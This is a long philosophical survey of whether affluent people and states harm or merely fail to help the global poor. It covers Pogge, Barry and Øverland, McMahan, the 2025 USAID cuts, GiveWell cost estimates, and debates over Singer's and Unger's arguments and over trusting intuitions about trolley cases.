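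Pogge's first reason is that affluent countries shape and enforce the international rules under which poor people live. Foreign governments and companies treat whoever controls a country as entitled to sell its oil and minerals and to borrow in its name, however that person came to power. A dictator can therefore pay his army with money from resources he has in effect stolen, and leave his subjects with the debts. Pogge's second reason is that affluent people use far more of the planet's natural resources than poor people do, and don't compensate them for going without. His third is that conquest, colonial rule, slavery and genocide helped create today's gap between rich and poor.

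Pogge proposes limiting what dictators may sell and borrow, and introducing a "global resources dividend", which would give poor people a small share of the value of the resources that countries use or sell. *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005), a reply to Pogge, points out that one could support such reforms simply as ways to help the poor. But Pogge wants to persuade people who recognise hardly any positive duties towards foreigners.

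Rajczi, in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, argues that the appeal to history will not persuade many of its opponents, because they also deny that old wrongs create present debts. They can reply that nobody knows who would now be better off without colonialism, or by how much. They can add that today's taxpayers did not commit the wrongs and that the original victims are dead. Many people now living in poor countries would never have been born if history had gone differently, so it is hard to say that history made them worse off. Rajczi claims only that these replies are plausible and widely held, not that they are correct, but this is enough to defeat an argument that is supposed to rely on premises its opponents accept.

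The objection applies only to the third ground. A person who owes nothing for eighteenth-century crimes may still have a duty to stop harming people now.

### Worse off than what?

Harming people usually means making them worse off than they were before, or than they would have been if things had gone on undisturbed. Pogge instead compares the present rules with the best feasible alternative. On his view, we harm the poor when we help to impose rules that foreseeably leave many people without their human rights, although feasible reforms would have avoided this. A reform is feasible if it would work once enough people wanted it, so powerful countries cannot make it infeasible by refusing it.

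Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, test this baseline on two imaginary countries, Rich and Poor, that can choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Yearly deaths from poverty in Poor |
|---|---|
| No trade | 10,000 |
| Trade under rules like those of the World Trade Organization | 8,000 |
| Free trade, without Rich's tariffs and subsidies | 6,000 |
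| Trade under rules that favour Poor, with a small tax to relieve poverty | 2,000 |

Suppose the two countries agree on free trade, which results in 4,000 fewer deaths than no trade. On Pogge's view, Rich now contributes to 4,000 deaths, because the fourth arrangement was feasible. Had Rich refused to trade, it would have contributed to none, although 10,000 people would have died. If contributing to harm in this sense were as hard to justify as killing, Rich would have to choose no trade over free trade. Barry and Øverland find that conclusion very puzzling.

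They think Rich may still be acting wrongly. Perhaps Rich ought to adopt the fourth arrangement, and it may be wrongly exploiting Poor's weak bargaining position. They deny only that any such wrong is of the same kind as killing.

A defender of Pogge could reply that the real poor do not have the option of no trade. They already live under rules that richer countries enforce, and they cannot leave. This is a fair point about the example, but it turns the complaint into one about imposing unfair rules. Such rules may be a serious injustice even when they leave everyone better off than no rules would, but in that case they do not seem to violate the strict ban on killing.

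The ordinary baselines have problems too. Lichtenberg observes that when someone runs you over and breaks your leg, we know your leg would otherwise be unbroken. But nobody knows how people in former colonies would be living if colonialism had never happened. She thinks the idea of a negative duty becomes obscure where we cannot establish a baseline.

### Doing, allowing and enabling

Barry and Øverland try to classify what rich countries do without relying on a baseline. They ask two questions about an agent who is connected with a harm. Was the agent relevant to it through something she did? And does a complete causal process, an unbroken sequence of events, run from her action to the victim? Three of their cases, which Woollard (2019) discusses in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, show the possible answers:

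- In Push, Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill. She acts, and an unbroken sequence leads from her push to his injury. She *does* harm.
- In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way but doesn't. She *allows* harm.
- In Remove, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue takes the rock away. She acts, but no causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. She *enables* harm.

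Barry and Øverland found in surveys that people disagree about whether Sue does harm in Remove. They are more inclined to think she does if she knew that Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. People don't need these details to classify Push.

To find out how strict each duty is, Barry and Øverland ask what you may do to save your own limb from a runaway cart. If a second cart is heading for Sue and you have one rock, you may use it to protect your limb and let her die, but you may not put it where it will crush an innocent person's skull. In the intermediate case, the rock already lies between Sue and the second cart. They think taking it is clearly impermissible, though perhaps not as bad as crushing someone. They conclude that you must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Woollard does not find it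 clear that you must leave the rock where it is.

Suppose that selling food to Rich would lift people in Poor out of severe poverty, but Rich puts a tariff on the food or subsidises its own farmers, and people in Poor die as a result. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial accused American cotton subsidies of "killing" farmers in Burkina Faso. Barry and Øverland disagree, arguing that Rich enables the deaths. Rich does more than allow them, because it has acted, but it acted by blocking trade that would have prevented them, much as Sue removed the rock.

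This classification matters because people may use proportionate force against someone who is about to kill. If imposing tariffs counted as killing, the victims or their allies might be entitled to use force to stop it. Barry and Øverland say the critics of tariffs overlook this implication.

Barry and Øverland give a further example to show that enabling is easier to justify than killing. Poverty kills 10,000 people a year in one poor country and 1,000 in another. Subsidising producers in the first would save all 10,000 but double the deaths in the second to 2,000. They think we should probably pay the subsidy, whereas very few people would say we may kill 1,000 to save 10,000. But most people would turn the trolley, which kills one to save five, so they already accept some killings at a worse ratio. The example therefore shows that subsidies differ from killings like the one in the Footbridge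 case, but not as clearly that they differ from turning a trolley.

Some ways of enabling harm are much harder to justify than others. You may not give a loaded gun to someone you have good reason to think will murder with it, even to save your own life. According to Barry and Øverland, you also may not buy resources from someone if you are certain the money will enable him to kill, even to avoid losing a limb. These cases support Pogge's complaint about dictators who sell their countries' oil much more strongly than they support his complaint about tariffs. But you may duck when someone shoots at you, even if the bullet then hits the person behind you. A tariff that protects a country's own vulnerable people could resemble ducking.

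For most tariffs and subsidies, then, the crucial question is how much it would cost a rich country to end them. Barry and Øverland suspect that the costs are lower than politicians claim, and ending a subsidy would probably save money. Subsidies that lower world food prices also have mixed effects on the poor, hurting those who farm food for export and helping those who buy imported food.

Woollard thinks this account leaves out who has a claim to the barrier, apart from needing it. In her boulder example, driving a car out of the boulder's path removes a barrier whoever owns the car, but it counts as doing harm only if the car is the victim's. To judge a trade policy, then, we have to ask whether poor farmers have a claim to the trade that would have saved them. They probably have no claim that foreigners buy their cotton, but they have a better claim that governments not interfere when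 foreigners want to buy it. On her view, a tariff might therefore be closer to doing harm than a subsidy is.

### Purchases and tiny contributions

Even if governments harm the poor, it does not follow that each of their citizens does. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, accuses Pogge of leaping from states' responsibility to individuals'. Lichtenberg connects individuals to harm more directly, through what they buy. Sweatshop workers may have made your shirt, and the sale of a mineral in your phone may be paying for war in the Congo. The fuel you burn contributes to climate change, which will affect the poorest people most. She calls these the New Harms. No single purchase causes them, and the buyer rarely sees the result.

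Avoiding the New Harms takes constant attention and research, whereas negative duties used to seem easy to fulfil because most people can get through life without killing or robbing anyone. Lichtenberg concludes that if a duty to help is suspect because it would take over our lives, a duty not to harm is now open to the same objection.

She also thinks that $100 sent to Oxfam is likelier to make a difference than $100 worth of effort to avoid harmful products. She denies that only results matter, though if they did, a person might have more reason to fulfil the positive duty than the negative one. Some purchases involve a wrong, such as theft or the exploitation of a worker, that does not depend on how many people buy. A person can refuse to take part in that wrong, as a moral vegetarian refuses meat. Burning fuel is harmful only because so many people do it, so the objection to it is that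 it is unfair to consume at a rate that would be disastrous if everyone did the same.

These are good reasons to think that a tiny contribution can be wrong, but they don't make the duty to avoid it very strict. The duty not to kill is strict because almost no loss excuses breaking it. In Lichtenberg's example, James may not kill his uncle even if sparing him means losing $10,000, but a cost of $10,000 does reduce Emma's responsibility to help the homeless. Hardly anyone would say you must lose $10,000 rather than buy one sweatshop shirt.

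Lichtenberg suggests that the law of accidents may be a better model than the law of murder. Under a test devised by the American judge Learned Hand, a person is liable for failing to take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the gravity of the harm. She notes that the New Harms are different, because each buyer contributes a fraction of a harm instead of risking a whole one. But if we put the buyer's fraction in place of *P*, the right-hand side is often very small, and even a modest burden would excuse the purchase.

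Derek Parfit warned against reasoning like this. He thought we should ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If the total harm is great, each act may be very wrong. This test would stop millions of people from each excusing themselves, but it does not tell them how much to give up, and Kahn (2023) still describes people's duties about such harms as unclear. Lichtenberg answers that people should do their fair share, and that laws can make this easier. For example, when San Francisco banned plastic bags from its supermarkets, shoppers no longer had to find out for themselves whether the bags did harm.

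A duty based on fair shares ends once a buyer has stopped contributing to the harm and has compensated for past contributions, whereas Unger's donor must go on giving as long as there are lives to save. The fair-shares duty is also owed to the people the purchases harmed, who may not be the people a donation would help most. Someone starving for reasons unconnected with world trade would have no claim on this basis. So Pogge's approach may give affluent people a stricter but less demanding duty, and Singer's argument would still be needed to justify a duty to give beyond that.

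### Taking aid away

Governments can also affect the poor by withdrawing aid. This is an action, but it works by removing protection, and people judge such actions very differently from case to case. In one case, a person leaps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a net that stands by itself and runs off to other work, and then the person's enemy takes the net away. The enemy clearly kills the person. But a doctor who takes a patient off a respirator to save five new arrivals seems merely to let the patient die.

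The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, proposed criteria that separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out as three questions:

1. Did the person who removes the aid also supply it?
2. Is the aid self-sustaining, or does it require more from the supplier?
3. Is the aid already operative?

On McMahan's account, someone who withdraws aid merely lets the victim die if he supplied the aid himself and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise he kills, as the enemy does when he removes a net he did not supply. The doctor who switches off the respirator lets the patient die, because he supplied the machine and it has to go on running. McMahan also allows one person to act on another's behalf, so a second doctor could switch it off for the first and still merely let the patient die.

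### The American cuts of 2025

On his inauguration day in January 2025, President Trump ordered a three-month pause in all foreign assistance. The New York Review of Books reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio then told projects to stop work, exempting emergency food programmes and military aid to Egypt and Israel. According to *Starving The World’s Poor Is One of Trump’s Most Reprehensible Acts*, in Current Affairs, the administration later cancelled 83% of the programmes of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and moved the rest to the State Department.

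Estimates of the resulting deaths differ in what they measure. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, forecast about a million. Harford (2025), in *The many tragedies of ending US aid*, reports that they expected 675,000 deaths if humanitarian assistance fell from $8.8 billion to $2.5 billion. He cautions that the forecast could prove wrong if the United States changed course or other donors filled the gap. *Humanitarian Aid for Minerals*, an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, cites a later estimate from a Boston University model that nearly 800,000 people may have died within a year of the cuts, about two-thirds of them children. This figure is also a model estimate, not a count of recorded deaths.

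Some early studies predicted that the foreign aid cuts would cause millions of deaths. *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness*, a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog that fiercely criticizes the cuts, says these studies had serious methodological problems and assumed the government would abolish foreign aid entirely, when it instead made large cuts. The post also mentions that data from South Africa show no increase in deaths. South Africa has stronger institutions than many other recipients and could respond better, so this is weak evidence about the rest, but it is a reason to doubt the highest estimates. The blogger's own low figure is 100,000 deaths a year.

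There is much better evidence that some people died. BMJ's *USAID cuts* (2025), a post on a medical ethics blog, describes Babagana Bukar Mohammed, a seven-year-old Nigerian boy with sickle cell disease. When he developed a fever in February 2025, his mother took him to a nearby clinic, but it had closed because of the stop-work order. He died that night of a treatable condition.

### Whether the cuts were killing

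A commenter on the blog Judgment Misguided (2025) compared cutting off life-saving aid to unplugging a respirator, and called it active killing. On McMahan's criteria, the comparison instead supports the conclusion that cutting off the aid lets patients die, because the United States had supplied the aid and a clinic that needs new money every month is not self-sustaining. Patheos' *Starving Children in Sudan* (2025) asks whether there is a moral difference between gassing children and withholding food that is already in warehouses and earmarked for them. By McMahan's test, withholding the food is also letting die, since the food was not yet operative. Woollard's view similarly supports treating donors who stop a payment of their own money as allowing harm rather than doing it. In Marshall's interview with her, *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, she applies this view to cancelling a direct debit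 to a charity.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the cuts were probably more like killing. The post focuses on Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort. Musk was blocking programmes that Congress had the power to fund or close, not withholding his own money, and the blogger considers the way he did this legally dubious. It would be like seizing control of a hospital and ordering the staff to stop treating patients.

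This is the best argument for calling the cuts killing, because it challenges the answer to McMahan's first question. If officials had the authority to act for the United States, they were like a doctor switching off the hospital's own respirator; if not, they were more like the enemy who took the firefighter's net. Whether the cuts were killing would then depend partly on American constitutional law, which is no odder than Woollard's view that whether a driver does harm depends on whose car he takes.

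Bentham's Bulldog also gives a weaker argument, that a person is responsible for killing if the victims would have lived had he not acted, or had he never existed. Kagan's case of the king who lets his brother starve is a counterexample, and the test would also count anyone who cancels a direct debit to a charity as a killer. The blogger concedes that the test is imperfect.

The people whom the cuts left midway through treatment, with medical devices inside them, may be different. On McMahan's 1993 account, a person who withdraws aid lets the victim die only if he is not causally responsible for the victim's need. If the treatment created the need for further care, abandoning these patients was closer to doing harm. The same condition makes Pogge's argument relevant again, because if American policy had helped to make people too poor to buy medicine, cutting off their medicine could complete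 an earlier harm.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, reject McMahan's criteria altogether. They think you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. A mother who does not feed her baby lets it die, since it would also have died if she had been unconscious. But someone who disconnects a patient from life support causes the death, whoever owns the machine. By this definition the cuts caused deaths, because programmes already running would have continued if nobody had decided to stop them.

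Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. On his account, aid counts as continuing if it uses resources that properly belong to the supplier, which seems to mean resources the supplier may rightfully take back. If so, nobody can defend the cuts as only letting die, and therefore easier to justify, without first showing that the government was entitled to take the aid away.

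But Persson and Savulescu do not think that killing is in itself worse than letting die. They consider it absurd to say that you may never withdraw aid that you were free not to give. So a critic who uses their definition to call the cuts killing still has to show that stopping aid is worse than never sending it. McMahan also doubts how much the distinction matters. In a passage that Stafforini quotes in *doing and allowing*, McMahan asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of a life that will be lost.

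Barry and Øverland give a third answer. In their theory, cancelling a programme enables harm, because it removes protection without starting a causal process that reaches the victim. A government must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. Here, keeping the programmes would have cost little. USAID received just over 1% of the federal budget in 2023, and Bentham's Bulldog says the cost-cutting effort as a whole made a negligible difference to the budget. So if a rich country has any serious duty to save lives cheaply, the cuts are hard to defend even if they merely let people die.

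According to the blogger, conservatives replied online that by this reasoning everyone who fails to donate to an effective charity has killed people too. This is a good reply to the claim that the cuts counted as killing simply because people died. It has little force against someone who, like Bentham's Bulldog, thinks ordinary people also act wrongly when they don't donate.

Still, suddenly stopping aid can be worse than never giving any, because people come to rely on it. Woollard thought you might have to give notice before withdrawing money a village had come to depend on. Babagana's mother took him to a clinic she had reason to expect would be open. If the United States had never paid for it, another funder might have, or she might have known to go somewhere else.

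## Whether famine relief resembles the bystander's choice

Officials who close a clinic take away help that its patients were already getting, whereas a private person who throws away UNICEF's letter never offered any. Gabbard and Unger both hold that this person's situation is relevantly similar to a trolley case. Some differences between the two situations count mainly against Gabbard's argument for taking this person's money, and others count mainly against Unger's argument that the person has a duty to send it.

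### Distance

Singer wrote in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person you can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He granted that we are more likely to help people near us and may judge better what they need. But he argued that relief organisations have observers on the spot who can direct our money almost as well as we could direct it in our own street.

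Kamm is the best-known defender of the opposite view. The usual comparisons between ponds and famines change many things at once, so she devised two cases that differ only in distance. In both, she is visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, and she alone can save one of them, by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that will scoop the child out. The pond is beside her in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks her duty is stronger when the pond is beside her. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she reasons that what is close "looms larger" from a human perspective, that morality allows us to act from that perspective, and that by doing so we acquire strong duties to people near us.

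People who may give priority to their own surroundings should plausibly also take more responsibility for them. At most, this implies that the duty to a distant child is weaker than the duty to a nearby one, and a weaker duty could still require giving $500. People's reactions also seem to depend on distance less than one might expect, since Unger reports that most readers approve even of theft to save ten people in a remote Amazon village.

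Distance hardly affects Gabbard's argument. Kamm explains how people's location affects what they owe, not what others may do to them. A signalman who could turn the trolley from a control room a hundred miles away would have the same permission to do so as a passer-by.

### Other people who could help

The bystander is alone at the switch, whereas millions of people could answer UNICEF's letter. Singer used his row of vintage-car owners to argue that this excuses nobody. In 1972 he had considered a donor who reasons that £5 from everyone in his position would be enough, so he has to give only £5. Singer replied that the donor knows the others are not giving £5.

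The donor can still complain that he is doing other people's share. This is a fair complaint against the people who gave nothing, but not against the starving child. If two children are drowning in a pond and one of the two adults beside it walks off, the other must still save the second child after saving the first.

Other donors change what a gift achieves. The American charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) explains that if you send $50 to a programme it would have funded anyway, it can move $50 of its own money to the next programme on its list. The same happens between large funders. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant that will buy 92 million mosquito nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell counts only about 46 million of them as additional, mainly because without the grant, the Global Fund, another large funder, would have bought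 nets with money it will now spend on delivering them.

A lone bystander does not have to make such a calculation. But an evaluator can estimate the effect and include it in the cost of saving a life, so it changes how much good a donation does without changing whether anyone has a reason to donate.

### Emergencies and standing needs

In *Islands in a Sea of Obligation*, Schmidtz compares two cases in which you can save a life at a cost of $100. In Accident, you come across a car crash and will save a victim if you stop. In Famine, you receive a letter requesting the money. He considers several reasons why a duty to stop may not imply a duty to give. Outsiders who intervene in a famine may do more harm than good. People accept some duties because these give their lives meaning, and must reject others for the same reason. Institutions also help determine what we can expect of one another.

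Other philosophers treat rescue as a distinct duty. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* describes it as a special duty of justice that arises from a direct physical encounter. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue from an imperfect duty to help the needy. A perfect duty requires a particular act, whereas an imperfect duty leaves some choice about whom to help, when and how much.

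Treating giving as an imperfect duty fits the way most people give, but it does not excuse people who never give, since an imperfect duty is still a moral requirement. A child with malaria may also be in an emergency. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of Congolese children die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to about 56% of those deaths. Each of these children faces a danger about as sudden as a runaway trolley. The need is ongoing only because other children will fall ill next month, which raises the question of how often one person must help.

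Gabbard thinks the difference matters more. Thomson's rescuers may break into the locked box because the child will die before anyone can arrange something better. When a need lasts for decades, there is time to persuade the owner or to pass a law.

### Unnamed victims and uncertain effects

The five on the track are particular people who will die unless someone turns the trolley, whereas a child who receives a mosquito net would probably have lived without it. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of a net at about $6 and of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at $5,500, or around 900 nets per life. Neither the donor nor the child ever learns whose life the nets saved.

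This might matter because a drowning child has a complaint against the passer-by, whereas each of the 900 children can complain only of losing a very small chance of being saved. But suppose fog covers the pond, and you can hear a child in the water without knowing which of 900 local children it is. You should still wade in, because not knowing who is in danger doesn't excuse you from helping.

The case is different if you don't know whether anybody is in danger. Suppose the pond is silent and there is a 1 in 900 chance that a child is in it. You don't have to ruin a $200 suit to find out. But if wading in would cost you only $6, you would be much like someone deciding whether to pay for one net, and it isn't obvious that you may walk on.

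A gift of $5,500 saves one life on average, but any particular gift may save several people or nobody. If each net's effect is independent of the others, the number of lives saved roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that the gift saves nobody is e⁻¹, or about 37%. After ten such gifts, that chance falls to e⁻¹⁰, less than 1 in 20,000. People who give for decades can therefore be almost as confident as the bystander that someone is alive because of them.

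Errors in the estimate itself do not average out like this. GiveWell (2017) recalls finding mistakes in a widely used published estimate that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. For the Congo grant, GiveWell's own estimates range from 5.4 times its benchmark at the 25th percentile to 20.8 times at the 75th, nearly a fourfold difference. However, it found that earlier net campaigns in the country had reduced child deaths by roughly as much as it had predicted. Even if saving a life cost $22,000, four times the current figure, losing that sum would still be much less bad than dying or losing a leg. The uncertainty reduces how many lives a donor can expect to save, but not by enough to undermine Unger's comparison with the trolley.

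### Single acts and general practices

Schmidtz (2016), in *After Solipsism*, objects to reasoning from pond cases. He thinks the Pond case is like solitaire, where the outcome depends only on your own moves, rather than chess, where another player responds, because it has one player, is not repeated and does not require anyone to learn to cooperate. His advice there is "Wade in. Save that baby. Then get on with your life." In a famine, farmers, officials and other donors all react to what you do, and giving unconditionally may give them an incentive to leave the work to you.

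Schmidtz uses hospitals to illustrate the effects of a practice. Hospitals save lives partly because patients trust that no surgeon will sacrifice them, and surgeons who killed one patient to save five would destroy that trust. This effect is easy to miss in the Transplant case, which describes a single operation. Schmidtz also applies Singer's principle beyond famine relief. If we should always prevent bad things when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice, we should apparently ship our toxic waste to wherever it would shorten people's lives less than it shortens ours. He thinks Singer left out whatever part of morality forbids this.

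Schmidtz attributes the end of famines to institutions that let farmers grow food and sell it where the price is good. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's finding that famines have never occurred in market democracies, and United Nations figures showing that the number of undernourished people fell from 1,015 million in the early 1990s to 805 million in 2012–2014. He objects that Singer's principle demands too little, because people can satisfy it by contributing without making anything better.

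Schmidtz's objection is serious for some kinds of aid, such as free grain that ruins local farmers, but much weaker for mosquito nets. A two-year-old will not cooperate less because she received a net, and GiveWell estimates that only about 25% of Congolese children would sleep under one without mass campaigns. Governments and other funders might cooperate less, and GiveWell says it does not know whether such a large grant will lead them to cut their own spending. But Singer can agree that donors should take such reactions into account, since his principle supports only gifts that prevent something bad. The objection therefore affects what to fund more than whether to give.

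The objection is stronger against Gabbard. One accountant who secretly robs a billionaire does not change how other people work and save, but if everyone knew that anyone might take their property whenever it could save a life, they would hide it, guard it or stop producing it. Schmidtz holds that all successful societies have treated rights as firm enough to rule out calculating case by case. A tax with published rates is compatible with such rights, so the objection is much weaker against compulsory aid through a legislature than against Unger's thefts.

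### One rescue or an endless series

The rescuer at the pond has only one child to save, but a donor who saves one child could always save another. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* notes that more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes.

Garrett Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) examines how small sacrifices add up. Suppose it would be wrong to refuse a small sacrifice that would save a life. Once you have made it, you can save someone else with another small sacrifice, and it seems wrong to refuse that too. If you judge each sacrifice on its own, you must keep giving until the next gift would harm you so much that the same harm would excuse you from saving a life directly. Cullity calls this the iterative approach. On an aggregative approach, what you have already given counts towards excusing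 you from the next gift.

Most people would expect a man who has already pulled three children out of the pond this week to pull out a fourth. The aggregative approach could excuse him, which is an awkward consequence for a view that otherwise sounds like common sense.

Cullity rejects the extreme demand for another reason. We sometimes have a duty to help people keep the friendships, projects and pleasures that make their lives good, as well as a duty to keep them alive. But nobody has a duty to help someone get what it would be wrong for them to have. If the extreme demand were correct, it would be wrong for affluent people to have lives with much room for such things, and we would have no duty to help them have such lives. Since we clearly do have this duty, Cullity concludes that the demand is false.

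A follower of Singer can reply that starving people have no surplus to give away, so it would not be wrong for them to enjoy friendship and music. But Cullity needs only one affluent person whom we ought to help partly so that she can keep enjoying such things. Suppose an affluent neighbour will lose the use of her hands, and so be unable to play the piano, unless you drive her to hospital. You ought to drive her, and her piano playing seems to be part of the reason. To resist the argument, the follower of Singer would have to say that only her pain and lost earnings count.

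Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) responds to Singer's case with a different one. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and will continue until she reaches the bank in person. On her way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue takes five minutes and so costs her $200. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

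Singer's principle requires Lisa to go on rescuing children until she has almost nothing left, and never to rebuild her life afterwards. Timmerman thinks she is permitted, at least once in her remaining eighty years, to stop the hackers early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. If so, the principle is false, because an evening at the theatre is not nearly as important as a child's life. He argues that we condemn the passer-by in the Pond case because we assume such a rescue will hardly ever be necessary.

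Some consequentialists will say that Lisa must give up the theatre. Timmerman answers that Singer meant to rely only on beliefs his readers already have, and most readers do not believe she must. Singer also distrusts intuitions about particular cases, but if readers should ignore their reaction to Lisa, they should ignore their reaction to the Pond case too. Singer could still defend his principle as plausible in itself, but without the Pond case it would lose its most persuasive support.

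Timmerman refutes only the claim that we may never stop giving. He is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue a great many children, and he suggests that we owe aid agencies as much as she would owe the children. His case may make real donors' duties look larger than they are, because Lisa saves a life for $200, while a donor now needs more than 27 times that sum to save one. On the other hand, Lisa has to spend her days wading through ponds, while a donor only has to make a payment.

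### What one person would owe

In *International Aid*, Badhwar (2006) attributes to both Singer and Unger the thesis that affluent people must donate all their surplus. The amount depends on which of their rules one applies. A hypothetical woman, Nora, is single with no dependants, earns $80,000 a year after tax, has $100,000 in savings and will work for another forty years at the same pay.

GiveWell reports the average cost of saving a life through each of its four top charities in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for nets. The calculation below uses the highest figure. GiveWell expects the Congo grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted. In the 1990s Unger used a figure of about $200 per child.

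- **Singer's strong version.** The stronger of two principles that Singer proposed in 1972 requires Nora to give until a further gift would cause her as much suffering as it relieved. Singer wrote that this would reduce donors to nearly the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. But Nora can give nothing if she loses her job, so assume she may keep $20,000 a year to stay healthy and employed, and a reserve of $10,000.
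- **Unger's dictate.** She must give at least 51% of her assets and 20% of her income.
- **A limit on total sacrifice.** Suppose she owes 10% of what she earns over her career and nothing more.

| Rule | From savings | Each year | Total over 40 years | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's strong version | $90,000 | $60,000 | $2,490,000 | about 453 |
| Unger's dictate | $51,000 | $16,000 | $691,000 | about 126 |
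| 10% limit | $0 | $8,000 | $320,000 | about 58 |

With a limit on the total, the timing of her gifts matters. If Nora gave $60,000 a year, she would reach the limit in her sixth year and owe nothing afterwards, however many children still needed help.

No argument so far shows that the limit should be 10%. The case of Bob's Bugatti suggests that it might be much higher, since the car is worth more than Nora would give in forty years under Singer's strong version. She could reply that hardship matters more than dollars. Setting the limit by hardship would be reasonable, but most people would still have to give far more than they do now.

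The higher price also changes Unger's story of the trolley and the envelope, in which $100 would save thirty children. Saving that many now costs about $165,000, more than twenty years of Nora's gifts under the 10% limit. That is still a much smaller loss than the man on the side track suffers, so anyone who would turn the trolley still has to answer Unger. But the sum is no longer trivial, and someone could refuse to give it without being callous.

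The table's figures for lives saved would be lower if many people followed the same rule. In an illustration from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million saves a life for every $8,000. Singer's current advice is much milder than any of the three rules. Schmidtz reports that Singer asks people to begin with perhaps 1% of their income, which for Nora would save a life about every seven years. Schmidtz suspects that this request is likely to raise the most money, and that it may have nothing to do with how much people ought to give.

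### Whether people who must help must donate

These calculations assume that Nora should help by giving money. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, argues that Singer has never validly inferred a duty to donate from a duty to help. The best-known version of Singer's argument, from his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
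2. It is wrong not to prevent something bad when you can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
3. You can prevent such suffering and death by donating to aid agencies, without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
4. So you are doing something wrong if you do not donate.

Luczak objects that donating is only one way to prevent such deaths. You could also volunteer, help people directly, or campaign for better economic or climate policies. He examines the versions of the argument that Singer has published since 1972 and finds that each is either invalid or shows only that we ought to prevent some extreme poverty, as the one in *Practical Ethics* does. Even Singer's critics, including Timmerman, had called the argument valid.

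Taken literally, the argument is invalid, but it is easy to repair. The second premise applies to every death that you could prevent. Suppose Nora volunteers at weekends and saves a child that way. The $5,500 in her account would save a different child, and by the same premise it is wrong to let that child die too. Volunteering excuses her from donating only if it saves the same child or uses up the money. So Singer needs one further premise, that some people will die unless you donate, whatever else you do. This is hard to deny, since there are millions of preventable deaths a year.

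Luczak repairs the argument differently, by adding the premise that we ought to help in the most effective way, but then rejects that premise. He imagines someone who believes that unjust institutions cause most poverty and who wants to devote her limited time and money to reforming them. Having to give everything to the most effective charity instead would make her abandon commitments that make her who she is. Luczak compares this objection with the philosopher Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism. The objection is a good reason to doubt the added premise, but Singer does not need that premise. As long as his second premise stands, the reformer must also give away whatever she has left over.

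Luczak's conclusion is much more plausible if there is a limit on how much a person must sacrifice in total. If Nora owes $8,000 a year or an equivalent effort, and has already put that much into campaigning, she need not donate as well. She may still have to choose her campaign carefully if Pummer's rule against saving the smaller of two groups covers effort as well as money. Luczak still thinks that people who neither donate nor help in any other way are acting wrongly.

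## Whether judgments about trolley cases can be trusted

Luczak asks whether Singer's conclusion follows from his premises, but much of the wider debate depends on premises people accept because of their reactions to imaginary cases. Gabbard starts from the fact that most people approve of turning the trolley. Kamm revises her principles until they fit her judgments about dozens of cases. Unger and Singer use some of the same cases to argue that such judgments often mislead us. The dispute matters for the duty to give because hardly anyone thinks it wrong to throw away UNICEF's letter, and if that reaction is good evidence, Singer is probably mistaken.

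### Preserving reactions or escaping them

Preservationism is Unger's name for the view that our reactions to particular cases nearly always reflect our deepest moral values, so a general principle has to fit those reactions. He counts Kamm, Thomson and Quinn among the philosophers who come close to holding it. His own view, Liberationism, is that many reactions come from habits of thought that have nothing to do with our values, and that moral philosophy should free us from those habits.

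A Liberationist already holds some moral convictions, chiefly that we must do a great deal for innocent people in need, and uses them to decide which reactions to distrust. A critic could fairly complain that this assumes the answer to the question about giving. Unger therefore needs evidence against ordinary reactions, and people who don't share his convictions must be able to accept that evidence.

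He begins with George Washington, who owned 277 slaves near the end of his life and could have freed some of them long before he died. Many slaveholders around Washington saw nothing terrible in the practice. The example shows that people can be comfortable with a grave wrong when it is common, but not that keeping one's money is such a wrong.

Unger's main evidence is that our reactions conflict. People condemn the motorist who abandons the wounded trespasser, yet they excuse someone who ignores UNICEF's letter, although answering the letter would cost less and do more good. Unger concludes that both act wrongly. He admits that logic alone would equally allow us to excuse both, a position he calls Negativism and dismisses as "repellently implausible". So he trusts some reactions, including the one to the motorist, and has to explain why the reaction to the letter is the distorted one.

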